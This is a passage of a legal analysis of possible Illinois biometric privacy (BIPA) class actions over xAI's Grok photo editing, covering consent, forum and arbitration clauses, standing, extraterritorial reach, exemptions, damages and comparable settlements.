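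As a matter of common sense, xAI has the stronger position here. Someone who uploads a selfie and asks for a better headshot obviously wants the software to do something with their face, so they have little reason to object when it does.

This defence would also excuse the scanners that worried Illinois legislators in 2008. Pay By Touch's customers knew they were putting a finger on a reader, and Alexander Rosenbach knew that Six Flags was taking his thumbprint. BIPA requires notice even in those cases, because a person can agree to a scan without knowing why the company wants it or how long it will keep the result. Grok's users know less than Rosenbach did, because they can't tell whether the software took a faceprint.

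Users of Amazon's virtual try-on tool made the same kind of choice, and it did not stop their case. On 17 December 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld the decision to let them sue as a class, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025). The ruling concerned class certification, so Amazon can still contest the claim itself.

xAI might point out that a prompt is typed, which makes it written consent in the most literal sense. But BIPA defines a written release as *informed* written consent, and the company has to supply the information first. Even if a judge accepted "turn this into a LinkedIn photo" as a release, xAI would still have to show that it had told the user about the scan, its purpose and its duration.

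An amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024 made it easier to get a release online. The old definition of a release covered only informed written consent and releases that employees sign as a condition of their jobs. The new one adds electronic signatures. An electronic signature can be a sound, a symbol or a process, so ticking a box or tapping a button is enough if it is linked to a record, such as a notice on the screen, and the person intends to sign that record.

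A request for an edit meets neither condition, because it isn't attached to a notice and the person typing it intends to get a picture rather than to sign anything. The amendment probably hurts xAI more than it helps, because the company could now obtain releases by adding one screen and can no longer say that getting them from millions of users would be impractical.

Accepting the terms of service when opening an account is a closer case, since a user who clicks to accept may well intend to sign something. But SpaceXSI also treats people as having agreed if they merely use Grok, which is hard to call a signature. The privacy policy, where a user would expect to read about biometric data, is expressly not part of the terms, and xAI's *Terms of Service* already said so in 2025. The current terms have users acknowledge that xAI may handle their information as the policy describes, so a judge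 might read the two together, but the combined document would still need to disclose a face scan.

The closest thing to a release is a clause in the October 2026 terms in which users give SpaceXSI a perpetual and irrevocable right to use a person's "image, likeness, voice, or other similar attributes" for any purpose. xAI could call this signed permission to process faces, but BIPA requires a specific purpose and length of time, and the clause limits neither. It also doesn't mention scans or biometrics, and it came too late for Padilla, whose suit was already in the news on 12 October.

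People who use Grok inside X accept X's terms instead. X announced in 2023 that its privacy policy would cover biometric data (Taylor, 2023). A general clause like this has the same problem unless it tells users what data a photo edit collects from their faces and how long that data is kept.

### People in someone else's photo

Consent is hardest to establish when the face belongs to someone other than the user. Section 15(b) requires a release from the person scanned or their legal representative. A mother can probably sign for her young son, but not for her sister or a colleague who appears in her photo.

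xAI deals with this by contract. Users promise SpaceXSI that they have obtained every permission and consent it needs to use what they upload, and agree to cover its costs if their content leads to a claim. Those promises might let xAI recover money from the person who uploaded the picture. They can't supply a signature that the sister never gave.

During the Canadian investigation, xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner that they had no process for getting consent from people depicted in deepfakes, and that this responsibility fell mainly on users. The commissioner recognised that verifying consent could be impractical for a chatbot open to anyone, but replied that the companies had created this difficulty by designing their products that way.

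An Illinois judge may be more sympathetic to xAI on this point. In *Martell*, Judge Harjani asked how a company can notify someone it can't identify, and that is a strong objection when the person is a stranger in the background of a holiday photo. xAI couldn't confirm that a photo shows only the account holder without comparing faces, which would require the sort of faceprint that it needs consent to create.

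To avoid the problem, xAI could ask users whether anyone else is in the picture and decline to edit it without those people's signatures. It could blank out other faces before the rest of the software processes them, though finding those faces would itself involve some analysis. It could also withhold the feature from Illinois, as Google did in 2018 with an app that matched selfies to museum portraits. The most reliable solution would be an editor that never computes anything a court would call a scan of face geometry, and xAI may say it already has one.

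In January, Biometric Update relayed the argument that Grok extracts biological characteristics "without permission from the data subject". That argument is most persuasive for these bystanders, but Wilson and Padilla complain about selfies that users upload themselves, so their classes may leave bystanders out. A bystander who sued separately would have to prove the same face scan. One who had never used Grok would have an advantage over both men, because xAI could not easily hold that person to terms they never accepted, including the clause on where users must sue.

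## Which court decides, and the defences that could end the case early

xAI could try to move the Illinois suits to Texas, or have a judge dismiss them, before anyone examines what Grok does with a face. It is not known to have raised any of these defences against Wilson or Padilla. But it has fought over the choice of court in other suits about Grok, with mixed results.

### xAI's terms on courts, classes and arbitration

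Under SpaceXSI's terms of 27 October 2026, a user must bring any dispute in a court in Tarrant County or Wichita County, Texas. Neither county contains Austin, where the company has its main office. Texas law governs the dispute, and both sides give up jury trials and class actions.

The October terms added that if a judge finds the Texas clause unenforceable, the dispute goes to arbitration in Tarrant County before a retired federal judge. The arbitrator hears one user's claim at a time, in confidence, and can't issue an injunction. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, whereas BIPA lets a winning plaintiff recover those fees. Under the April 2026 version, which SpaceXSI issued as X.AI LLC, users accepted the Texas courts and the class waiver but not arbitration.

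The October terms also shorten the time for suing to two years and a day. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* (2023) that people have five years to bring a BIPA claim. Photo editing reached Grok's users during 2025, so no claim over an edit would be late before 2027, even under the shorter limit.

Having Texas law applied could hurt the plaintiffs more than having to litigate in Texas. Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas biometric statute, so a judge who applied Texas law would probably dismiss a private claim. When a federal judge transfers a case for convenience, the new court usually applies the first state's rules for choosing which state's law governs. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that those rules don't carry over when the transfer enforces a forum selection clause, a contract term that fixes where disputes must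 be heard. After such a transfer, a judge in Fort Worth would therefore use Texas's rules to decide whether BIPA applied.

*Atlantic Marine* also made these clauses hard to escape. Companies enforce them by asking for a transfer under section 1404(a) of the federal judicial code (*Williams v. X Corp*, 2025). If the clause is valid, the judge must grant the transfer except in unusual circumstances. The AI company Eliza Labs lost on this point in October 2025 because it had not shown the "grave inconvenience" needed to override X's clause, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). A plaintiff usually does better by arguing that they never agreed to the terms.

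### *Skaggs v. X.AI*

That argument succeeded against xAI in August 2026. Austin Skaggs, a Grok user in California, had sued the company in May, alleging that it shared users' data and conversations with third parties without consent (Top Class Actions, 2026). A week later, xAI asked to move the case to Texas. Judge Beth Labson Freeman, who had also ruled in the Flickr photo case against Google, refused on 13 August in *Skaggs v. X.AI, LLC*.

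Freeman applied California contract law. Under that law, a website's terms can bind someone who never read them, but only if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice and the person then did something that clearly showed agreement. Sites that make users tick a box usually pass this test. Grok had no box and relied on a line of text stating that signing up or sending a message counted as agreement.

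PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) describes both screens. The sign-up screen had a black background and four buttons, for joining through X, email, Apple or Google. Under the Google button was a line for people who already had an account, followed by empty space. A grey sentence at the bottom said that by continuing, users agreed to xAI's terms, with the link underlined in white.

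xAI called this a prominent banner directly beneath every sign-up button. Freeman answered that a person chooses one button and ignores the rest. Even someone who chose the lowest would next see the line for existing users and have no reason to read on. White text barely stood out from light grey, and the heading was white too, so the colour didn't signal a link. The only bright colours on the page were in Google's logo, well away from the notice.

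The notice on the chat screen was no better. The box where users type was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing in between. Freeman called xAI's claim that the notice sat directly beneath the box "patently untrue". The links in the notice weren't underlined either.

xAI did win one point. Freeman thought that someone who opens an optional account and keeps using it for sensitive matters should expect terms to apply. She compared the situation to a case about biometric data shared with a dating service, and a judge could easily extend the comparison to selfies. But expecting terms doesn't help a company whose notice people are unlikely to see.

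In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, law professor Eric Goldman wrote that the screens might have barely passed before the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Chabolla v. ClassPass*, but were clearly deficient now. He expected xAI to challenge the ruling on appeal and thought the design was trivial to fix.

### Why an Illinois judge could decide otherwise

Freeman's ruling doesn't bind a judge in Illinois, who might apply Illinois contract law instead. The Seventh Circuit also looks for reasonable notice. In *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), it refused to enforce a credit-score website's terms because the text by the button suggested that clicking meant agreeing to something else. In *Domer v. Menard* (2024), it enforced an online shop's terms because a clear notice appeared near the order button. Grok's notice was far from any button, so if Wilson and Padilla saw the same screens, they would have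 a good chance of keeping the case in Illinois.

But they may not have seen the same screens. Skaggs signed up in September 2025, and xAI could have changed the design since. Their statements could also hurt them. In two of the five decisions xAI had cited to Freeman in favour of its own or X's forum clauses, the plaintiffs had admitted seeing the terms. In a third, the links were blue and sat between the buttons.

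If either Padilla or Wilson kept using Grok, xAI could also try to hold him to the new October terms. Those terms treat continued use as acceptance and cover pending disputes, whenever the events took place. Padilla sued before they appeared and Wilson sued afterwards.

A judge may be reluctant to let a company change its terms this way. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, which Goldman discusses alongside *Skaggs*, a federal appeals court refused in August to send tenants to arbitration. It found the promise to arbitrate illusory because the company behind their rent-payment site could change its terms at will and bind anyone who visited. The court applied Maryland law, but SpaceXSI likewise promises little more when it changes its terms than to update the date at the top of the page.

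The arbitration fallback has a similar weakness, because the arbitration clause is part of the same contract and would not help xAI against a user who had never accepted the terms. It would help if a judge found that the user had accepted them but that the Texas clause was invalid. If xAI did get a case into arbitration, the plaintiff would lose the class action, as happened in the Lensa case. The company could then face many separate claims, since the National Law Review noted that BIPA plaintiffs also use mass arbitration.

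Federal arbitration law protects class waivers in arbitration clauses, so a waiver that applies in court is easier to challenge. In *Kinkel v. Cingular* (2006), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a mobile phone company's class waiver because a customer would have had to spend $125 to pursue a $150 claim. BIPA claims are larger, and plaintiffs can recover legal fees, so Wilson and Padilla would find it harder to defeat a waiver than Kinkel did.

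Even if a plaintiff persuades the court not to enforce the terms against them, xAI could raise the terms again at class certification. If other users signed up through a clearer screen, or ticked a box, xAI could ask the judge to leave them out of the class. It could also argue that working out who saw which screen would require too many individual inquiries.

### Grok on X and the deepfake suits

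X's terms, which govern the version of Grok built into X, have directed users to courts in northern Texas since November 2024. Social Media Today reported that the 2026 update added a jury waiver to the existing class waiver. Judges have enforced the Texas clause several times. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), the plaintiff didn't oppose the transfer, and the judge followed the earlier ruling in *Doe v. X Corp.*, a case where X had announced its new terms on a banner for a month.

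xAI relied on X's terms in the San José deepfake suit, which is before Judge P. Casey Pitts. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), the company argued that three plaintiffs had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of updated terms and had gone on using X. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and hadn't specified who saw which. They also objected that the company had revised the terms during the lawsuit. One plaintiff had joined in 2009, when users did not agree to be bound by future changes.

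On 28 September 2026, Pitts refused to transfer the case to Texas. xAI had also asked him to pause it because of related criminal proceedings, and he refused that too, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

xAI had more success in New York against Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who sued over nude images that Grok allegedly made of her. St. Clair conceded that she had seen the terms, and in June the judge ordered the case to Texas. Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported that the judge then refused to delay the move while she challenged it in a higher court.

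xAI has also sued St. Clair in Texas for breaching its terms by going to court in New York. She called that suit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). Wilson and Padilla could face the same tactic, though suing people who complain about selfies would attract bad publicity.

### State or federal court

Padilla's case is already in federal court. If Wilson sued in an Illinois state court, xAI would have 30 days after receiving the complaint to move the case to the local federal court, a step called removal. Plaintiffs often prefer to start in state court. Adams did so in his suit over Gemini, and so did the customers who sued two delivery robot companies in Cook County in October, as Oberoi reported.

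The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 allows removal to federal court when a proposed class has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is at stake, and at least one member comes from a different state than a defendant. The case against xAI would probably qualify easily. xAI is a Nevada company with its main office in Texas, and claims from just over 5,000 users would exceed $5 million even at $1,000 each, the lower of BIPA's two damages amounts. Removal would also let xAI seek a transfer under section 1404(a), which applies only between federal courts.

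A federal court can hear a claim only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. *Rosenbach*, the Six Flags thumbprint case, doesn't settle this, because it interpreted a state statute and standing comes from the US Constitution. Google won *Rivera* in 2018 because the plaintiffs lacked such an injury, but the same defence would probably fail today against a claim about consent.

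In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), Christine Bryant had given her fingerprint to use a vending machine at work. Compass, which had removed the case to federal court, argued that she had suffered an injury, while Bryant denied it because she wanted to return to state court. The Seventh Circuit agreed with Compass that taking her fingerprint without informed consent was a real injury, because it deprived her of the chance to refuse. But the court held that the duty to publish a retention policy was owed to the public at large, and that Compass's failure to publish one had not harmed her in particular.

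The court has since ruled on most of BIPA's other duties, in suits against the car-parts company Dakkota, Clearview AI and the burger chain White Castle.

| Duty | Leading Seventh Circuit case | Standing in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a), publishing a policy | *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020) | Not for failure to publish alone |
| 15(a), deleting data on time | *Fox v. Dakkota* (2020) | Yes, if the company kept the plaintiff's data too long |
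| 15(b), notice and release | *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020) | Yes |
| 15(c), no profiting | *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021) | Only if the plaintiff alleges a personal injury |
| 15(d), disclosure | *Cothron v. White Castle* (2021) | Yes |
| 15(e), security | None known | Unsettled |

Padilla's allegation that xAI kept faceprints could affect which court hears the case, because a federal court can hear a claim about late deletion but not one about a missing policy. Lack of standing rarely ends a BIPA claim for good. A federal judge would return a removed claim to state court, and a plaintiff who had started in federal court could refile in state court. xAI could have to defend the consent claim in one court and the policy claim in another.

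### Two class actions over the same users

If the Wilson and Padilla cases are in the same federal district, one judge can take both, combine them and choose lead lawyers for the proposed class. If they are in different districts, the court with the later case often pauses it or transfers it to the court with the earlier one. Padilla filed first, but that might not determine which court hears the cases. In *Research Automation v. Schrader-Bridgeport* (2010), the Seventh Circuit declined to follow a strict first-to-file rule and considered which court was more convenient.

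State and federal courts can't combine their cases. If Wilson sued in state court and the case stayed there, the state judge could pause it or dismiss it as a duplicate, but both cases could also proceed at the same time. If one court refused to certify a class, that wouldn't automatically stop the other plaintiff. The US Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Bayer* (2011) that such a refusal doesn't bind people who never became part of the class.

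A settlement, by contrast, can end the claims of every class member who doesn't opt out. xAI could negotiate with whichever team of lawyers would accept less, leaving the other with almost no one to represent. Lawyers call this a reverse auction. In *Reynolds v. Beneficial National Bank* (2002), the Seventh Circuit threw out a judge's approval of a class settlement partly because it suspected a reverse auction.

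Skaggs's proposed class also overlaps with both groups. PPC Land reports that it covers all US residents who have entered queries into Grok.com. His claims concern the disclosure of conversations rather than face scans, so his case is not a duplicate, but the Illinois plaintiffs would need to check whether any settlement he reached also released their claims.

### When the servers are outside Illinois

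An Illinois statute applies only within Illinois unless the legislature clearly provided otherwise, and judges have found no such provision in BIPA. The test, from *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), is whether the events took place "primarily and substantially" in the state. In that dispute over cheap replacement car parts, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to apply the state's consumer fraud law to customers elsewhere, even though State Farm had its headquarters in Illinois.

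When someone edits a photo with Grok, most of the visible events happen where the user is. A user in Chicago takes a selfie, uploads it, sees no request for a written release and receives the edited picture there. The computation may happen far away, since xAI's best-known data centres are in the Memphis area, but it is not public which servers handle edits for Illinois users.

In *Rivera*, Judge Chang treated the location of the face scan as one factor among several. The photos were taken in and uploaded from Illinois, and Google had allegedly failed to ask for consent there, which was enough to let the case proceed. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), concluding that legislators probably meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the relevant activity happened elsewhere. Otherwise, a company could avoid BIPA by putting its servers in Indiana.

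Companies have won when the link to Illinois was weaker. Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, who sued Google over the Flickr photos, also sued Microsoft and Amazon for obtaining the same collection. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled against them because people working for those companies had downloaded the collection outside Illinois. The judge decided it wasn't enough that the plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had originally uploaded their photos there. Wilson and Padilla have a closer connection if they sent their selfies directly to xAI from Illinois.

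The ruling that best supports xAI is *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services* (2021). A federal judge in Delaware dismissed one version of a suit by people who had phoned a financial company from Illinois, because the complaint didn't allege that their voices were analysed in Illinois. A selfie sent to a distant server resembles a voice sent over a phone line. But a chatbot company that deals directly with users can show them a consent screen, and if it doesn't, that failure happens on a phone or computer in Illinois.

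A careful complaint therefore states where the relevant events took place. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2025) against Fireflies.AI over an online meeting, Katelin Cruz alleged that she and the host were both in Illinois at the time. Wilson and Padilla would need similar facts about their uploads, and living in Illinois wouldn't be enough if they edited a selfie on holiday in Florida. Their claims about duties such as deletion and security would also be weaker, because those duties concern what happens on the servers.

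A related defence is that an Illinois court has no power over a company based elsewhere. In *Gutierrez v. Wemagine.AI* (2022), a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a BIPA suit over a Canadian app that turned selfies into cartoons, because the company had made the app available everywhere without aiming it at Illinois. This defence looks less promising for xAI, which has many more ties to Illinois residents, including paid subscriptions.

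### The exemption for financial institutions

Section 25(c) of BIPA exempts a financial institution, or an affiliate of one, that is subject to Title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That 1999 federal law makes banks and similar businesses protect their customers' financial information. The exemption covers the whole company, including activities unrelated to finance.

Courts have applied the biometric privacy law's exemption for financial institutions to organisations other than banks. In *Duerr v. Bradley University* (2022), students sued over exam-monitoring software that allegedly captured their facial data. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the suit because the university counted as a financial institution through its involvement in student lending.

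In its November 2026 motion to dismiss the AI training suit, Meta argued for a broader reading, under which its financial services subsidiary makes it exempt from BIPA, Law360 reported. There is no known ruling on the motion.

Meta's argument depends on the word "affiliate". Under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, companies are affiliates if one owns the other or they share an owner, so a parent is an affiliate of its subsidiary. The wording doesn't settle whether the condition about Title V also applies to the affiliate. If it applies to the financial institution alone, Meta needs only a subsidiary that meets it. If the affiliate must meet it too, owning a payments business isn't enough, and Meta would have to show that Title V applies to Meta itself.

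The second reading explains the exemption better. Legislators had some reason to excuse companies that already had federal privacy duties, but Title V protects information from financial dealings, not selfies. On Meta's reading, a large technology company could escape BIPA by buying a small lender, and neither law would protect its users' face data.

xAI could copy the argument, because its sister company X has a payments business, X Payments, which holds money transmitter licences in most US states. xAI would have to prove that X Payments is subject to Title V, and a judge might not decide that from the complaint alone. If Meta wins, however, xAI will have a strong reason to try, because the exemption would defeat the BIPA claims even if Grok does make faceprints.

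## What xAI could have to pay

If the plaintiffs win, the amount xAI owes will depend mainly on how many people are in the class and whether xAI was negligent or reckless. BIPA sets a sum for each violation. Until 2024, plaintiffs could seek that sum for every scan, but an amendment now limits most of them to one payment each.

### Two levels of damages

Section 20 of the act, as amended by Illinois *Public Act 103-0769*, allows a winning plaintiff to recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Someone who proves a larger loss can recover that amount instead. The court can also make the company pay the plaintiff's lawyers and expert witnesses.

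The act doesn't define "negligent" or "reckless", so courts rely on their ordinary legal meanings. A company is negligent if it doesn't take reasonable care to comply. It is reckless if it knows there is a serious risk that it is breaking the law and continues anyway. A company that took reasonable care and still broke the act would owe neither sum, but a judge could order it to change its practices. xAI might have to show a consent screen, publish a deletion schedule and destroy any faceprints it holds.

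Wilson and Padilla probably don't need evidence of xAI's state of mind yet. Biometric Update's *Settlements mount in Illinois face biometric data privacy lawsuits* reported that a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over this issue against Onfido, which compares selfies with identity documents. The judge treated the two levels of damages as a question of what the plaintiff could recover, not whether he had a claim.

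Later on, the difference between the levels could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Internal messages would be the best evidence of which level applies, but plaintiffs also use a company's history. In Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), one of the voice-training suits, journalists and narrators argue that Meta knew about BIPA because it had already paid to settle two cases under it. They also point out that Meta withheld an AI voice translation feature from Illinois and Texas, which both have biometric laws.

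xAI has no known history of BIPA settlements. But X, which it bought in 2025, had defended Martell's BIPA suit the year before, and Padilla's complaint in October 2026 put xAI itself on notice. If Grok does scan faces and xAI changed nothing after that complaint, the plaintiffs would have a better case for recklessness over later uploads. xAI could answer that *Martell* and *Zellmer* gave it good reason to think it was complying. That is a reasonable answer if Grok uses only general embeddings, but a weak one if it runs a face recognition network.

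### *Cothron* and the count of every scan

The rule that every scan counts as a separate violation came from a dispute over the deadline for suing. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant in Illinois, where employees scanned a fingerprint to see their pay stubs or use a computer. She alleged that the company didn't ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. White Castle replied that her claim had arisen with her first scan in 2008, so she had sued too late.

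In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court sided with Cothron, four to three. The majority reasoned that White Castle's system had to capture her fingerprint each time to compare it with the stored copy, so each scan without consent gave her a new claim. The dissenters thought a company could obtain a fingerprint only once, because it already had it after the first scan. Justice David Overstreet made a similar point about disclosure, saying that you disclose your middle name to someone only the first time you tell them, however often you repeat it.

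White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion. The majority answered that it had to follow the act's wording even if the result was harsh. But it observed that damages appeared to be discretionary and that nothing in the act suggested legislators wanted to destroy businesses. It asked legislators to clarify their intent.

Under an amendment of 2 August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation of section 15(b), and that person can recover at most once. A matching limit applies under section 15(d) to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

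Someone who uploaded ten selfies to Grok would therefore normally have one claim for collection. Slight differences between the faceprints from each selfie probably wouldn't create more claims, because scans of the same finger also differ slightly, and legislators were responding to a case about repeated finger scans. Plaintiffs have a better argument in the words "same method of collection". If Grok used one system to answer questions about a photo and another to edit it, someone who did both might ask for two payments. There is no known ruling on that argument.

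The amendment also doesn't mention sections 15(a), (c) and (e). In *Marin*, the plaintiffs argue that each person can recover separately for each subsection a company breaches. Under that theory, a company that breached all five subsections would owe each person $5,000 if it was negligent or $25,000 if it was reckless. Padilla's allegations fit at least sections 15(a) and 15(b), so the theory could double what his class recovers.

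### Whether the limit covers older conduct

The *Marin* plaintiffs rely on the Seventh Circuit's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), but the judges in that case were deciding a different question, whether the 2024 limit applied to cases already pending when it took effect. In one such case, Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its facilities. At $5,000 a scan, he alone could have sought $7.5 million.

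On 1 April 2026 the judges held that the amendment applied to pending cases. Illinois courts generally apply a change in remedies to such cases, and the judges found that the amendment changed only what plaintiffs could recover, not what companies had to do. They also wrote that someone with thousands of claims under section 15 is entitled to at most one recovery, a statement companies can quote against the *Marin* theory.

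According to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, at least three federal trial courts and several state courts had previously ruled that the amendment was not retroactive. The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and that court could still disagree.

That disagreement shouldn't affect the Grok cases. X users could first ask Grok about a picture in October 2024, and photo editing followed in 2025. The limit was already law when Wilson and Padilla uploaded their selfies, so their claims don't involve earlier conduct.

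*Clay* matters more to them because the judges took the words "at most" as a further sign that a court can award less than the full amount. That discretion had already affected the first BIPA jury trial, the truck drivers' case against the railway BNSF. In 2022 the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver, which came to $228 million. After *Cothron*, the judge threw out the award because damages were discretionary and ordered a new trial on the amount. BNSF then settled for $75 million.

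### A hypothetical class of Grok users

Suppose a court certified a class of 100,000 Illinois residents who had each uploaded ten selfies. The table shows the maximum statutory damages, before legal fees.

| How the court counts | Negligent | Intentional or reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Once per person, the current rule for collection | $100 million | $500 million |
| Once per person for each of two subsections, the *Marin* theory | $200 million | $1 billion |
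| Once per upload, as plaintiffs could argue before the amendment | $1 billion | $5 billion |

There is no known public count of Illinois residents who use Grok or have uploaded a selfie to it. Illinois has a little under 4% of the US population, so if people used the photo features at the same rate in every state, a class of 100,000 would imply about 2.7 million such users nationwide. This calculation illustrates the assumed class size but isn't evidence for it.

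Better figures for class size usually come from the company during discovery. In the state court case over Siri, discovery before class certification established that Apple had about 2.6 to 3.9 million Siri users in Illinois, according to Duane Morris. xAI's account and upload records could similarly set an upper limit on the size of a Grok class, though they wouldn't show how many people had uploaded pictures of themselves rather than of other people or things.

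Plaintiffs also have to show who was in Illinois at the time. In *Svoboda*, the Amazon virtual try-on case, the plaintiffs proposed using billing addresses, internet addresses and signed statements, according to the Seventh Circuit's opinion. Amazon's expert said that, even by the lowest estimate, a mobile connection could be located to within 100 kilometres 54% of the time. The judges accepted that together these sources could show someone was probably in Illinois.

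The same approach might be less precise for Grok. Free users may never have given xAI a billing address, and a circle of 100 kilometres around Chicago includes parts of Indiana and Wisconsin. Signed statements would probably have to supply much of the missing information.

### The Apple Photos class

The suit over Apple's Photos app has the most money at stake of any current case about photographs. Nine Illinois residents are suing over the app's People album, which groups pictures of the same person. They allege that the app computes a faceprint from each face without the notice and consent that BIPA requires. Apple says that nobody can rebuild a face from a faceprint or use one to find a user's name, and that it has no access to the faceprints, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple Photos lawsuit over facial recognition data can move forward*.

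Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, who also presides over the Messenger filters case, certified the class on 5 June 2026. Apple had argued that the court would need to examine each person's situation separately. Rosenstengel replied that the app works the same way for everyone, and that Apple knows the names and email addresses linked to its accounts. She could therefore decide for the whole class whether Apple could identify people from their faceprints, with or without that account information, Cities 92.9 reported.

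She also saw no need to find out what each user knew about the feature, because that knowledge made no difference to damages, according to MLex's *In US privacy case over Apple Photo app, plaintiffs win class certification* (2026). That reasoning would help Wilson and Padilla if xAI argued that only some users understood how Grok edits a face. They could make the same argument about account names, since xAI also has information about the people who sign in.

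Consent might vary more among Grok's users than among Amazon's. In *Svoboda*, the Seventh Circuit treated consent as a common question because every shopper had clicked the same "try on" button. Grok's users write their own requests, and someone who asks it to "make my jaw look sharper" is probably more aware of what the software will do than someone who asks it to "change the background". The plaintiffs can answer that these differences don't matter because none of the requests is a written release.

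The judges in *Svoboda* also rejected Amazon's argument that the potential damages were too high for a class action. The plaintiffs had already spent more than $100,000 on experts to study the software, far more than one shopper could expect to recover. The class had an estimated 100,000 or more members, about the size of the hypothetical Grok class. In March 2026 the court refused to reconsider, and Amazon said it would ask the US Supreme Court to review the certification, according to Mealey's *Amazon Pledges To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification* (2026).

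Apple's plaintiffs estimate that as many as 6.5 million people could be in their case, about half the population of Illinois. At one payment each, that comes to $6.5 billion for negligence or $32.5 billion for recklessness. 9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos’ face recognition* sets out three groups:

- The main class covers Illinois citizens whose own device has put a picture of them in a People album since September 2016.
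- One subclass covers those who stored photos in Apple's iCloud service and whose album was tagged with their name or another identifier.
- The other subclass covers people with large iCloud photo libraries since March 2025, when newer software allegedly began storing faceprints on Apple's servers.

9to5Mac gives 6.5 million as the total for the main class and its two subclasses. Cult of Mac gives that figure for the main class alone and says the subclasses add about 1 million and 2.6 million people. That is probably double counting, because if someone is in the server subclass, their own device must also have put their picture in a People album.

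The Seventh Circuit refused Apple's request to appeal immediately on 30 June, according to *蘋果相簿遭 325 億美元集體訴訟,被指違規收集人臉資料*, a report from the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Apple broke the law, and in June both sides' requests for summary judgment were pending.

The Seventh Circuit's August ruling in *G.T. v. Samsung* puts much of the $32.5 billion in doubt. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) explains that companies can cite the ruling when biometric data stays on a user's device and they can't access it. Apple will probably argue that this describes its main class's data. That defence is weaker against the server subclass, which is more like a class of Grok users. If the subclass has 2.6 million members, their claims alone would be worth $2.6 billion to $13 billion at the statutory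 rates.

### What companies have paid in settlements

Companies have settled for much less than the statutory maximum. The table covers five cases involving facial data, including the Clearview AI settlement, which is no longer in force.

| Case | Total | Who claimed | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook photo tagging | $650 million | About 1.6 million people | $397 |
| Google Photos | $100 million | Unknown | About $95 |
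| TikTok | $92 million | About 1.4% of the class | About $167 in Illinois, $28 elsewhere |
| Instagram | $68.5 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Clearview AI | Value of a 23% stake in the company | Nobody paid | None |

The complaint in *Marin* lists the Facebook and Instagram totals with their case numbers. In April 2022, Biometric Update put the Facebook payment at $397 each for 1.6 million people, but that would total $635 million and leave only $15 million of the settlement for legal fees and other costs. The lawyers received $97.5 million, so the number of people paid was probably closer to 1.4 million.

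Google's payments were well below the $200 to $400 that lawyers had forecast. In the TikTok case, people across the country could claim, with larger shares for those in Illinois. One class member objected that the lawyers had done too little to publicise the settlement, citing a claims rate of 1.4%, and that their fees of more than $30 million were too high.

Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment, so the class agreed to take the value of a 23% stake in the company if it was sold or listed on the stock market. Each Illinois member would have received ten shares of the settlement, each member in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The Seventh Circuit threw out the deal's approval on 13 July 2026 (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*). The judges accepted that the payment could be uncertain, but objected that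 nobody had represented only the nationwide class when the lawyers divided the money.

The Clearview ruling could affect Grok's users if Skaggs's nationwide privacy suit ends in a settlement that also releases face-scan claims. Illinois users have a statutory claim that people in most other states lack, and the ruling would help them argue for their own class representative and lawyer.

Earlier settlements suggest only a very wide range for what xAI might pay. The $8.75 million deal over students' face and voice models came to about $13 per class member. At that rate, a hypothetical class of 100,000 would settle for $1.3 million. BNSF paid about $1,600 per driver, which would come to about $160 million for the same hypothetical class, but it settled after losing at trial and facing a $228 million award. If xAI settled before anyone had established whether Grok makes faceprints, it would probably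 pay an amount much closer to the lower figure.

### Whether the penalties are fair

Business groups object that BIPA punishes conduct that has hurt nobody. They warned in the Illinois Chamber of Commerce's *Cothron Amicus Brief* (2022) that counting every scan would produce "stratospheric" awards. The amendment mostly fixed that, but even $1,000 is a lot to award a user who asked for a headshot, received it and suffered no loss. Critics also think lawyers benefit most, since they typically take about a third of a settlement, according to Cities 92.9.

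Supporters of the law reply that companies would otherwise have little reason to comply. In *Rosenbach*, the Illinois Supreme Court wrote that legislators wanted to give companies the "strongest possible incentive" to follow the law. If a company owed money only after someone proved identity theft, it might decide that asking for consent wasn't worth the trouble.

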